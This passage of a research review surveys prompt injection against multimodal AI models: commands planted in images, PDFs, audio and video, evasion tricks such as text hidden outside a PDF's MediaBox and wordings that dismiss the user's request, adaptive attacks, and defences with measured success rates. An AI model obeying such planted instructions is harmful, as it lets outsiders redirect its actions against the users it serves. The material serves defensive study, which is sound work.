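Metadata is also fairly easy to remove, since a developer can pass on only a photograph's pixels unless the task needs the date or location. Hidden text in documents is harder to remove because different programs find different text. *PhantomLint* (2025) describes placing text outside a PDF's MediaBox, the outer boundary of its page. ChatGPT could read this text, but the common extraction tool pdftotext doesn't find it, so a filter built on pdftotext would miss a command placed there. Thienpreecha and Subramanian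 warn that checking only the embedded text can miss commands in the pixels, and that OCR alone can miss hidden text. Checking both takes more work. In the tests in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, displaying each PDF and running OCR on it took over 20 seconds on average, compared with less than 0.3 seconds for a scanner that inspected the file.

The most important measure is to limit what the assistant can do after it has read something from an outsider. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, argue that untrusted input should then be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that move towards this goal:

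- **Action-selector:** the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results.
- **Plan-then-execute:** the assistant decides on its actions before opening any file. If the clerk asks it to send a summary to the accounts department, a command in the invoice can't add another action, though it can change what the summary says.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model without dangerous tools reads each file and returns something very limited, such as yes or no to "Is this an invoice?" A malicious file can then do little more than get itself misclassified.
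- **Dual LLM:** one model uses tools but never reads the invoice, while another reads it but has no tools. Conventional software stores the second model's answer under a label. The first model can say where to put the answer without seeing what it contains.
- **Code-then-execute:** the model writes a complete program for the task, and the program then handles the untrusted data.
- **Context-minimization:** the system deletes material, such as the user's original request, from the model's context once it is no longer needed.

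None of these designs relies on the model recognising a planted instruction, so the same limits can apply to text, pictures and sound. But they make the assistant less flexible. Once its plan is fixed, it can't ask the supplier for an order number that it finds is missing from the invoice. Asking the clerk to approve each sensitive action preserves more flexibility, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe ones.

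### Attackers who can reach only one channel

The argument from existing text channels fails when the attacker has no text channel. Someone holding a sign beside a road may be able to reach a vehicle only through its camera, and someone phoning a voice assistant has only sound. Some agents that operate computers receive only screenshots, as *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) explains, so even text on a web page reaches them as a picture. Turning text into pictures doesn't help against these attackers, because the command is already in a picture or a recording.

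Permissions can still limit the damage. A caller who deceives a voice assistant can't get a refund above the limit set in separate software. But a vehicle has to steer using its camera images, so its developer can't simply forbid consequential actions after the vehicle reads a sign.

Ignoring every sign would also be dangerous. In *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), Chang, Xue and colleagues give the example of the words "turn right", which might direct a vehicle around a roadblock, point to a car park, or be an attacker's attempt to send it off a cliff. Most of the seven models they tested could read text placed in an image, but many did not use it when planning, even when it contained a useful warning.

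Chang and colleagues propose having one model list the instructions visible in the scene, a second judge whether to follow them, and a third make the plan. With this arrangement, misleading instructions succeeded at most 3.3% of the time, compared with at most 11.5% without it. Six of the seven models tested followed at least 90% of the helpful instructions, whereas none had followed more than 65% without it. The main improvement was therefore in following helpful instructions. A forged detour sign that looks official would still be hard to judge, as it would be for a human driver.

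### Where the two views disagree

Both views support switching off unused channels and limiting permissions. They differ on how much risk remains when an assistant needs several channels, which depends on four questions.

A model that can read smaller or fainter text can receive commands that a weaker model would miss. *Mind the Web* (2025) also argues that agents combining page code with screenshots have a broader attack surface because they perceive a page in more than one way. The opposing view is that a model can read a command without obeying it, and that a fuller view of the page gives it a better chance of spotting a mismatch.

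Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to follow instructions in images than in text, but also less likely to refuse harmful requests in images. The first tendency would make prompt injection harder and the second would make jailbreaks easier, so adding images could hinder one kind of attacker and help another.

OpenAI reports that smarter models have become less vulnerable to simple planted commands, and that attackers have responded with more elaborate deception. Each added channel should matter less if training improves faster than the attacks. Otherwise, a more capable assistant may give attackers more tools to misuse.

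Training the model can't repair a flaw in a decoder, so if larger and more complex programs have more vulnerabilities, that supports the view that added channels widen the attack surface. It is less clear that the same relationship between complexity and vulnerability would apply to a model's behaviour.

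## Whether better reading makes a model easier to hijack

A model can't follow a written instruction that it can't read, so better reading would seem to help attackers. An early experiment appeared to confirm this. Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues planted instructions in 500 images and showed them to five models (*Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, 2024). Newer models have since replaced all five, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the debate they started continues.

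Each image came with a list of questions and tasks, and the team picked two at random. The user's typed prompt contained the first. A white strip above the picture contained an instruction to ignore that request and do only the second. The attack counted as successful if the model did only the second task and did it correctly. It succeeded 15.8% of the time against GPT-4V and 6.6% against Gemini, but only 1.8% against InstructBLIP, 1.4% against BLIP-2 and 0.6% against LLaVA-1.5.

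The team then tested each model's reading with 500 questions about images containing 100 to 150 characters of text, because the planted instructions averaged 134 characters. Across the five models, reading accuracy and attack success had a correlation of 0.861, where 1 would mean the two rise together in an exact straight line.

### How much five models can show

A correlation from five points is very uncertain. Fisher's method, a standard way to estimate the uncertainty, converts the correlation r into a quantity z whose error depends only on the number of points, n:

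z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)) = ½ × ln(1.861 ÷ 0.139) ≈ 1.297

standard error of z = 1 ÷ √(n − 3) = 1 ÷ √2 ≈ 0.707

The 95% interval for z is 1.297 ± 1.96 × 0.707, or −0.089 to 2.683, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.09 to 0.99. The data are therefore consistent with both no correlation and an almost perfect one. With 20 models, the same correlation would have given an interval of 0.68 to 0.94. Fisher's method also treats the models as random draws from a larger population, but the team picked these five by hand.

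GPT-4V and Gemini were also better at nearly everything, and testing more models would not have solved that problem. Kimura and colleagues list three abilities that a successful attack required: reading the characters, following instructions, and doing the second task well. The two strongest models had all three, so the experiment doesn't show which one mattered.

The attack success rate also depends on the third ability, doing the attacker's task correctly. InstructBLIP switched to the attacker's task 4.4% of the time but got it right in only 41% of those cases. GPT-4V switched 17.0% of the time and got 93% right. If InstructBLIP had been as accurate as GPT-4V, its attack success rate would have been 4.1% instead of 1.8%, without it switching any more often.

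The same paper provides the best evidence against a simple link between reading and hijacking. The team added a line to GPT-4V's system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, telling it to ignore instructions in the image. The attack success rate fell from 15.8% to 1.8%, although GPT-4V could presumably read the strip as well as before.

### Legibility as a threshold

One way to separate the two causes is to treat an attack as having two steps:

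chance of success = chance that the model reads the instruction × chance that it obeys an instruction it has read

Better reading can make a model much easier to hijack if it reads badly, but makes little difference once it reads well. Suppose a model obeys 10% of the planted instructions it reads. If it improves from reading 20% of planted instructions to reading 95%, the attack success rate rises from 2% to 9.5%. Reading all of them would raise the rate only to 10%. If the model still read 95% but obeyed 60% of those, the rate would be 57%.

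*Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found roughly this pattern by varying text size. The researchers printed 1,000 harmful requests as black text on white images, in twelve font sizes, and gave them to four models with a typed instruction to follow the text in the image. These are jailbreaks, so the numbers measure failures to refuse rather than obedience to an outsider, but the model reads the image the same way in both kinds of attack.

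Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the attack's success rate rose from 1.2% with 6-pixel text to 10.5% at 8 pixels and 21.6% at 10. Larger text didn't help, and the rate stayed between 16% and 19% up to 28 pixels. The other three models also levelled off once the text was readable, at 6% to 8% for GPT-4o, 41% to 48% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 73% to 76% for Mistral-Large-3. Legible text therefore worked about ten times as often on Mistral as on GPT-4o.

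The threshold also differed between models. At 6 pixels, Qwen3-VL-4B already complied with 24% of the requests, half its highest rate, while Claude complied with almost none. Better reading helps an attacker who uses print this small. Damaging the image had a similar effect to shrinking the text. Heavy blur cut Claude's compliance rate from 18.0% to 0.7%, and rotating the text by 30 degrees halved Mistral's rate but didn't change GPT-4o's.

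Balakrishnan and colleagues also used two separate models to turn each image of text and the same words typed into vectors, then measured the distance between them. The shorter the distance, the more often the attack worked, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 across the font sizes. Unlike the 2024 correlation, these compare one model with itself under different conditions. They are good evidence that clearer text is more effective against a given model, but they don't explain why one model complies more than another.

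### Good readers that don't obey

In *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found many models that read an instruction well but did not usually follow it, which suggests that reading is not the main cause of hijacking. Each photograph they used had a sentence printed on it telling the model to answer with a particular word when asked about, for example, an object's colour. They then asked that question and counted the attack as successful only if the response was exactly the attacker's word.

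The experiment tested fourteen models, twelve of them open models from four families. The table gives the results when the attacker's word was "sorry". Sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Family | Attack success rate by model size |
|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 7B: 0% · 13B: 0% · 34B: 0% · 72B: 68.8% |
| InternVL-v2.5 | 8B: 0.1% · 38B: 26.3% · 78B: 1.6% |
| Ovis-v2 | 8B: 9.1% · 16B: 39.0% · 34B: 14.3% |
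| Qwen-v2.5-VL | 7B: 0.3% · 72B: 90.3% |

In a separate test, the team asked the models to output only the instruction in the image. The smaller models usually copied it exactly, so an inability to read it doesn't explain why they rarely followed it during the attack. Most models could still copy the instruction when the team made it nearly invisible, for example by printing it in near-black on black.

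They may come from another weakness. The instruction was conditional, and a small model might read it but fail to apply it to the user's question. The strict scoring could also hide some influence, since a model that answered "Sorry, the bus is red" would count as unaffected. The study therefore separates reading from hijacking better than Kimura's did, but it doesn't fully separate hijacking from the ability to follow instructions. Its fourteen models also provide less evidence than fourteen unrelated models would, because models in one family share much of their design. The most vulnerable model was the largest in two of the four families and a middle-sized one in the other two.

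Comparisons within a single model are more convincing because they hold its abilities fixed. GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer 60.0% of the time when that answer was "sorry" and 0.5% when it was "suicide". For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 66.5% and 1.5%. The two instructions differed by one word and were equally easy to read. Ovis-v2-16B answered "sorry" 39.0% of the time, but never did so when Cheng and colleagues rephrased the instruction to tell it to ignore everything else. Starting the user's prompt with a request to ignore text in the image lowered the rate from 60.0% to 12.0% for GPT-4o and from 90.3% to 41.9% for the largest Qwen model.

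### The claim that reading protects a model

Contrary to Kimura, Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) argue in *Seeing the Threat* that built-in OCR "substantially strengthens" a model's resistance to jailbreaks. This is plausible because a model that recognises a harmful request in a picture can refuse it, whereas one that picks up the words only vaguely may answer without detecting the harm.

Their tests of four open models provide some support for the second half of this idea. LLaVA-1.5 couldn't transcribe words from an image. But when the team matched its internal vectors for the image to the nearest words in its vocabulary, they found "method", "illegal" and "organ", all related to the request in the image. So a model may respond to the gist of text it can't transcribe. This is a small exception to the two-step formula above, which assumes that a model either reads an instruction or doesn't.

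The results don't support the main claim. Of the four models tested on FigStep, a set of harmful requests printed as images, only Qwen 2.5 VL and InternVL 2.5 transcribed text accurately. Qwen fully answered 60% of the requests, the highest rate, and InternVL answered 22%. LLaVA, which couldn't read the words, answered 48%. Llama 3.2 Vision answered only 4%, but mostly because 84% of its responses were irrelevant, which suggests confusion more than safety.

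Qwen and InternVL did refuse far more often than the others when the attack used altered pixels and no printed request. This resistance is useful, but it doesn't depend on reading. Ren and colleagues conclude that the two models that read well are still susceptible, and they blame weak safety training across text and images. The study can't show whether reading protects a model or endangers it, because it compares only four models and they differ in many ways.

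### When nearly every model can read

By 2026 the leading models differed much less in their ability to read. In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and called their accuracy at reading text in images near-perfect. The models were much worse at describing how the text looked, especially its font style. This could matter for security, since people use lettering, among other clues, to tell an official notice from a forgery.

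The seven models in Chang and colleagues' study of helpful and misleading signs also read well. Most found an instruction printed on an image more than 80% of the time, and their transcripts closely matched the printed text. The models then planned how to edit a picture or move objects around a room, with an instruction printed in the corner of the image. The team counted a model as following the printed instruction if its plan was closer to the printed goal than to the user's.

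GPT-5 read the text well but followed none of the misleading instructions and only 3.7% of the helpful ones, such as a copyright notice. GPT-4o followed 8.0% of the misleading instructions and 65.0% of the helpful ones. Under the two-step formula, if two models each read at least 80% of the instructions, differences in reading can make one follow them at most 1.25 times as often as the other. GPT-4o followed helpful instructions about 18 times as often as GPT-5, so nearly all of that difference must come from what the models did with the text after reading it.

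Chang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that models respond more to both helpful and misleading instructions as their perception improves, although GPT-5 is an exception in their own data. Another of their results supports this conclusion better. When they used only the first step of their defence, which lists the instructions visible in the scene before the model plans, misleading instructions succeeded more often against six of the seven models and less often against GPT-4o. The success rate rose from 5.5% to 36.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 11.5% to 29.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

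So getting a model to pay more attention to text in an image can make it easier to mislead. But the extra step also meant that the planner received the words as typed text, and the experiment doesn't show whether the added attention or the typed text was responsible.

Wording also mattered. The team raised the average success rate of misleading instructions against GPT-4o from 7.8% to 28.7% by adding phrases that dismissed the user's request and pretended the task was already complete. When the team also added warnings and a symbol, the rate fell to 4.7%. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no wording had a success rate above 6%.

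A model can ignore nearly every written instruction, as Qwen did, and still be vulnerable to pictures. When the team used Qwen's internals to compute a faint pattern of noise with no text in it, the noise steered the model's plans towards the misleading goal 94% of the time. The same noise almost never worked on GPT-4o.

### Where text from an image enters a model

Behavioural tests can't show whether a model that didn't follow an instruction failed to read it or read it and disregarded it. Researchers can look for the answer inside open models. A language model is a stack of layers, each revising the vectors it receives from the layer below. Steinberg and Gal impaired reading in five small models by removing certain directions from these vectors. They also used this method to find where in the stack text from an image starts to influence the model's answer.

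Removing a direction is simple geometry. If h is a vector inside the model, and d is a direction of length 1 that separates photographs with text from copies with the text painted out, then removing d gives

h′ = h − (h · d) d

where h · d measures how far h extends along d. For example, if h is (3, 4) and d is (1, 0), then h · d is 3 and h′ is (0, 4). Everything the vector held along the first direction is gone, and the rest is unchanged. Steinberg and Gal did this at one layer after another and recorded how much worse the model read.

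In Qwen3-VL-4B, reading of signs and labels worsened most around layers 16 to 20 of 36. The sensitive layers were 3 to 9 of 32 in Phi-4, and 2 and 3 of 36 in InternVL3.5-4B. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models' designs explain the difference. Phi-4 and InternVL receive all their visual information at the first layer, while Qwen receives it in stages over several early layers and may therefore finish handling text later.

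The signal was also surprisingly simple, with a single direction in Qwen3-VL-4B accounting for 72.9% of the variation between the original and painted-out photographs. When the researchers instead painted out random areas without text, the main direction accounted for only 12.3%, and removing it lowered reading accuracy by just 0.1 percentage points. So the method seems to pick out text, not just the traces left by editing.

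Removing the text directions could help to diagnose an attack. If a model gives a strange answer about a photograph and the removal returns the answer to normal, words in the picture probably caused the problem. If the answer stays strange, altered pixels are a more likely cause. Steinberg and Gal also propose watching the sensitive layers for planted instructions while a model runs.

Steinberg and Gal didn't test this on real attacks, and it may not be enough to stop them. The directions they found carry text in general, so a monitor would presumably react to a harmless street name as well as to a command. The best layer varied with the material. In Qwen3-VL-4B it was layer 18 for everyday photographs, 30 for a general reading test and 4 for infographics. Suppressing text also lowered the larger Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on general questions about photographs from 72% to 58%. The method requires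 access to a model's internals, and they warn that it may not work on dense documents, where text is hard to separate from layout.

Planted commands can also be harder to disable in a page image than in text. Liu and colleagues also tried to disable such commands in Qwen3-VL-8B by stopping the rest of the model from using the positions that held them. When the document was given as text, this cut the success rate of a command to add a marker to the answer from 90.6% to zero. When it was given as a page image, the rate fell only from 53.1% to 46.9%, and the command stopped working only when they blocked the whole page. The encoder had apparently already spread the command into its vectors for other parts of the page. A defender may therefore have to cover the command before the encoder processes the image.

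### Being able to read and being disposed to obey

The same team tested the two steps separately on newer models. They planted three kinds of command in 90 documents: add a marker after the answer, put the answer in a special format, or replace it with a fixed phrase. One test asked the model to copy out the planted passage without acting on it, and another asked an ordinary question about the document to see whether the model obeyed the command. These are the results for page images.

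| Model | Command | Copied out | Obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Add marker | 91.1% | 37.8% |
| | Change format | 97.8% | 57.8% |
| | Replace answer | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | Add marker | 51.8% | 0.0% |
| | Change format | 54.4% | 0.0% |
| | Replace answer | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Add marker | 66.9% | 0.0% |
| | Change format | 72.0% | 2.2% |
| | Replace answer | 75.6% | 76.7% |

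Gemini read best of the three models and was the easiest to hijack with the first two commands, as Kimura's correlation would predict, but it never obeyed the third. Qwen read less well and replaced its answer in three quarters of the trials. Ranking the models by reading ability would not predict both results.

Even the copying test partly measures obedience. When the documents arrived as text and contained the command to replace the answer, Qwen copied out the passage in only 1 of 90 trials (1.1%). In the other 89, it read the text but carried out the command instead of copying.

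Liu and colleagues then kept the pages the same and changed only the user's message, which either permitted or prohibited the operation described in the document. When the user permitted it, Gemini carried out the first two commands every time, even from images, where it had seldom done so under the prohibition, so it had been able to read and perform them all along. Permission greatly increased GPT-5-nano's compliance when the document was text but increased it much less when the document was an image, so difficulty reading or using the image may still partly protect that model. Zhang and colleagues also found that six models followed almost every instruction in an image when they received no other instruction.

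Better reading lets more planted instructions reach a model, but a developer can change how often the model obeys them without changing how well it reads. For example, fine-tuning a model to act on instructions in images could make it easier to hijack even if it read no better than before.

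## Whether an instruction works better as text, image or sound

A planted instruction can reach a model as typed words, as a picture of those words or as speech. If models obeyed all three equally, each new channel would give an attacker another way to deliver the same attack. Zhang and colleagues tested this in September 2026, starting with harmless instructions. They wrote 21 conflicting pairs, such as a request to answer in French and a request to answer in German, so that a sensible reply could satisfy only one. They gave six models one instruction as text and the other as an image. They varied which instruction was the text and which came first, and ran every combination five times, for a total of 420 queries per model.

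When text and image instructions were given together, all six models followed the text more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed it about twice as often as the image, and Kimi-K2.6 about 300 times as often. Kimi's ratio is imprecise because it followed the image only about once in 420 queries. Poor reading of the images can't explain the difference, since the same models followed image instructions that were given alone.

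This preference is sensible in ordinary use. People type their requests and attach pictures as material to work with, so an assistant should usually favour the typed words when the two conflict. But an attacker's text appears in emails and web pages, which the assistant should treat as material whatever their format. Zhang and colleagues therefore went on to test real attacks.

### The same attack as text and as an image

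Their defence, called Pictionary, turns any text from an outsider into an image of black letters on a white page and passes only that image to the model. The developer's instructions and the user's request stay as text. The clerk's assistant would receive a supplier's email as a picture. The developer's software makes the picture, so an attacker can't use this route to send a malformed image file.

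The team tested the defence on two benchmarks. In DirectInject, a user asks for a summary of a document and answers to three questions about it, but the middle of the document contains a command to do something unrelated, such as transfer money. Four documents and 14 commands make 56 cases. In AgentDojo, agents work in simulated banking, office, travel and messaging systems, and the command is in material they retrieve. The team used 130 of the AgentDojo cases. They tried seven attack wordings on every case and counted the attack as successful if any of them worked.

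| Model | DirectInject, text | DirectInject, image | AgentDojo, text | AgentDojo, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 14.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.0% | 0.0% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| Qwen3.6-plus | 96.4% | 58.9% | 60.8% | 22.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.4% | 7.1% | 50.8% | 12.3% |
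| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 64.3% | 32.3% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.2% | 55.4% | 83.1% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 46.4% | 90.0% | 49.2% |

*Attack success rates with fixed wordings, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Attacks never succeeded more often with commands in images than with commands in text, and they usually succeeded much less often. But the choice of model mattered at least as much as the channel. On DirectInject, commands in images succeeded against Gemini 3.1 Pro about ten times as often as commands in text succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7.

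Misreading explains a little of the gap between text and image attacks on AgentDojo. An attack there succeeds only if the agent gets details such as the account number right, and models sometimes miscopied long numbers from images. Counting attempts with wrong details as successes raised GPT-5.4 mini's image rate from 7.7% to 12.3% and its text rate from 29.2% to 32.3%.

The same errors reduce performance on some legitimate work. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rendering lowered GPT-5.4 mini's success rate from 66% to 56% and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 66% to 57%, while Kimi-K2.6 stayed at 65%. These agents have to quote the old code exactly to edit a file, and one wrong character makes the edit fail. On customer-service tasks, success fell by only 0.9 to 2.1 percentage points. The cost of running the models rose by 26% to 55% across both kinds of task.

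Liu and colleagues followed up with 191 documents and six models, most of which were not in the earlier test. The marker and format commands worked less often as page images than as text against all six. Against GPT-5-nano, the success rate of the marker command fell from 78% to zero. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed at most about 5% of any kind of command as text and none as images, so rendering could only reduce its compliance slightly. However, the command to replace the answer still worked 78% of the time as an image against Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 99% as text, a weakness that a test using only the marker command would have missed.

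Liu and colleagues also found that enlarging the type from 20 to 32 pixels, or widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels, raised the rate at which Qwen obeyed the replacement command by over 25 percentage points. Developers who lower the resolution to reduce this risk would lose accuracy, because Qwen also answered ordinary questions less accurately when the pages were coarse. Even at the default setting, its score on questions that combine two passages fell from 59 with text to 37 with images. Three of the other five models showed no drop on these questions.

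### When attackers adapt

Zhang and colleagues also ran three kinds of adaptive attack. In one, a small language model learned by trial and error to write short endings for an attack. In another, AI agents proposed whole attack texts and revised them based on the target's responses. In the third, seven professional testers spent 144 hours and submitted 2,894 attacks, 386 of which worked against at least one model.

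The team then pooled the attacks from all three methods and tested them as both text and images on six models in AgentDojo's banking tasks. It counted a case as a failure for the model if any attack in the pool succeeded.

| Model | Text | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 97.6% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.3% | 31.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.8% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100.0% | 97.8% |
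| GPT-5.5 | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.3% | 11.9% |

*Share of banking cases in which at least one adaptive attack succeeded, from Zhang and colleagues.*

The gap between text and images is large for Claude Haiku 4.5 and small for the two strongest models. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 6 of 42 cases as text and 5 as images, and for GPT-5.5 the numbers were 8 and 7. Both models resisted most attacks in either form, so rendering the instructions as images could not have prevented many, but it also failed to stop most of the attacks that did work. Nearly every attack on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite succeeded in both forms.

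Haiku's 97.6% text rate comes from AgentDojo tests in which the team told it that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. Under the default prompt, Haiku often held off when a payment request was unclear, and no attack in the reported trials succeeded. The 97.6% therefore describes a version of Haiku that was unusually willing to act, but the comparison between text and image is still fair because both used the same prompt.

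Attacks developed for text often failed as images. Against GPT-5.4 mini, the learned endings succeeded in 86.7% of DirectInject trials as text, but never when the team rendered them as images. Endings developed for images succeeded in 1.0% of trials. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the text endings' success rate fell from 92.9% to 14.3% when rendered, but endings developed for images reached 56.1%. So an attacker who knows that the defence renders text as images can sometimes recover much of the lost success rate.

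Trying several wordings of a command can nearly close the gap between image and text attacks. Liu and colleagues prepared different wordings of each command, ranked them on one set of documents and tried the best ones on another. With one attempt, the marker command succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B 37 percentage points less often as an image than as text. With eight attempts, the difference shrank to 3 points. The format command succeeded on every document in both forms. Results for these two commands were similar on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but GPT-5-nano remained harder to attack through images throughout. The gap may therefore matter much less to an attacker who can send eight emails than a single-attempt test suggests.

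### What a second channel adds

GPT-5.4 mini's results on AgentDojo can be put into the formula for an attacker who may try every channel. The fixed attacks succeeded in 38 of the 130 cases as text (29.2%) and in 10 as images (7.7%). The attacker's chance with both channels depends on how far those cases overlap:

- **Full overlap:** images work only where text also works, so the chance stays at 29.2%.
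- **Independence:** the chance is 1 − (1 − 0.292) × (1 − 0.077), or about 34.7%.
- **No overlap:** the attacker succeeds in 38 + 10 = 48 cases, or 36.9%.

The published rates don't show how much the two sets of results overlap, but a large overlap is plausible because both came from the same seven wordings and the same model. Whatever the overlap, images add at most 7.7 percentage points for an attacker who already has text.

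If the developer instead renders all untrusted text as images, the attacker can no longer use text and succeeds in only 7.7% of cases. The ability to read images can thus raise the attacker's success rate by up to 7.7 points if images are added to untrusted text, or lower it by 21.5 points if they replace it.

An attacker can gain little from adding a second channel when the first already succeeds in most cases. Against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, text attacks succeeded in 117 of 130 cases and image attacks in 64. Text failed in only 13 cases, so text must also have succeeded in at least 51 of the 64 cases where images did. Adding images could raise the attacker's success rate from 90% to at most 100%.

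### The same attack as speech

Zhang and colleagues repeated the DirectInject test with speech to find out whether the protection is specific to vision. Software converted each untrusted document to speech, and the model received the recording without a transcript. The attack success rate fell from 27.3% to 1.3% for GPT-Audio-Mini and from 50.5% to 15.8% for Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus.

These numbers appear to count each of the 392 attempts separately, while the earlier table counts a case as a successful attack if any of its seven attempts worked. These numbers therefore can't show whether speech protects better than images. The text figure for Qwen is probably too low, because its provider's system rejected all 56 attempts that used one of the wordings before they reached the model. If the 50.5% includes those as failures, attacks succeeded in about 59% of the attempts that reached Qwen.

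Under attack, the models still answered most of the user's questions correctly from recordings. GPT-Audio-Mini scored 91.3%, compared with 100% from text. Qwen scored higher from recordings (93.4%) than from text (82.1%), though the rejected attempts may have lowered its text score. The team presents speech as a proof of concept, since turning every document into a recording would add delay and cost.

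Both tests used clear synthetic speech in place of a document. They don't cover a stranger's voice mixed with the user's, where the model may fail to identify which speaker to obey.

### Why models obey text more readily

Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instruction tuning, which relies mostly on written requests. To test this, they ran the DirectInject attacks on four open models before and after tuning and compared the results.

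| Model | Text, before → after tuning | Image, before → after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 9.5% → 26.2% | 0.0% → 11.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.4% → 69.0% | 0.0% → 4.8% |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 14.3% → 90.5% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 50.0% → 57.1% | 2.4% → 4.8% |

*Attack success rates, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Tuning increased obedience to text more than obedience to images in all four models. The increases were largest in Qwen3.5-9B and InternVL3.5-1B, where tuning added 67 and 76 percentage points for text but at most 5 for images. However, InternVL3.5-38B already had a gap of nearly 48 points between text and images before tuning, so tuning can't be the whole cause of the gap. Zhang and colleagues also note that the tuned versions had gone through several kinds of further training, which makes it hard to attribute the increases to any one of them.

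In their second experiment, they turned 12,379 harmless instructions into images and trained three open models to answer them. The training data contained no attacks, yet the success rate of attacks delivered as images rose by 13 to 19 percentage points in all three. They left the vision encoders unchanged, so better encoders can't explain the rise.

This experiment is the stronger evidence for the explanation, because the researchers made the change themselves. However, it had no control group of models trained on the same instructions as text. That training might also have made the models more likely to follow instructions in images, by making them more likely to follow instructions of any kind. The experiment still shows that ordinary, well-meant training can weaken the protection.

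A picture's appearance may matter too. When the team put the untrusted text inside a mock page of search results, attack success fell by a further 6 to 8 percentage points for three of the models. The models may have learned to treat search results as text to read and report, though the experiment doesn't isolate the reason.

### Screen agents and files that are already images

Training an agent to operate a computer from screenshots resembles the experiment with harmless image instructions, because the agent has to act on on-screen messages, such as one saying that a password is too short. This training would therefore probably also make the model more likely to obey instructions in images. A developer who relies on rendering text as images for defence would then have to retest after every model update, since the defence could work less well on a model that is better at using screens.

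No one has yet tested one model before and after training on screens to measure directly whether that training widens its attack surface. But current screen agents do follow planted instructions. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, adaptive attacks on defended agents succeeded about 92% of the time on average, whether the agents saw only screenshots or also received a list of the page's elements.

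Pictionary does not help when the content is already an image, such as a scanned invoice. Attacks through such content can work well. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) reports success rates of 47%, 47% and 85% for visual prompt injection with no defence in place.

In *Erase the Injected Region*, Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how often two small open models carried out commands planted in sound, images and video. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B completed the attacker's task in 8.5% of audio files, 4.6% of images and 26.9% of videos. For the 7B version, the rates were 8.0%, 8.3% and 16.3%. Commands in video worked most often on both models, possibly because they filled the screen for part of the clip, whereas in images they occupied a block beside the picture.

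The attacks do more damage than their success rates show. The smaller model fully carried out only 8.5% of the attacker's commands, but the planted speech reduced its accuracy on the user's own questions from 60.6% to 25.9%. It is therefore much easier to make the assistant fail than to control it.

The researchers trained the defence using two copies of the model. One copy stayed fixed and received a file with the planted command blanked out, while the other received the attacked file. They trained the second copy to predict the same next word as the first, so it learned to ignore the command while still using the rest of the file. After training, no attack in the main tests succeeded, and the smaller model's accuracy on attacked audio returned to 60.1%.

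That is a better result than Hong and colleagues got from ARGUS, an earlier defence that alters the model's internal activations. ARGUS blocked nearly all the audio attacks but left accuracy at 33.1%. However, every planted command in the tests occupied one continuous region, and nobody revised the attacks to defeat the new defence. The tests therefore show that a model can learn to ignore commands in media without ignoring the media itself, but not how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

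### Planting a false answer instead of a command

*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (Chen and Ghadiyaram, 2026), first released in April 2026, seems to contradict the modality gap. Chen and Ghadiyaram asked models questions about videos and planted a message with a wrong answer, which might, for example, call a cat a horse. They added the message as a line in the typed prompt, as speech mixed into the soundtrack or as text on the screen, and counted the attack as successful if the model gave the planted answer.

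| Model | Visual questions | Sound questions | WorldSense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 58.7 / 24.3 / 50.3 | 72.3 / 34.9 / 46.2 | 76.9 / 60.6 / 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1.9 / 2.4 / 5.8 | 2.8 / 6.2 / 10.2 | 36.6 / 48.3 / 49.8 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.8 / 0.8 / 2.6 | 3.4 / 6.7 / 12.2 | 53.8 / 43.4 / 56.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.8 / 0.2 / 1.5 | 1.2 / 1.7 / 2.6 | 46.6 / 32.2 / 41.0 |

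*Attack success rates in percent, in the order typed text / speech / on-screen text, from Chen and Ghadiyaram. The first two columns come from MMA-Bench, which asks what is visible or audible in a video. WorldSense has multiple-choice questions that draw on both.*

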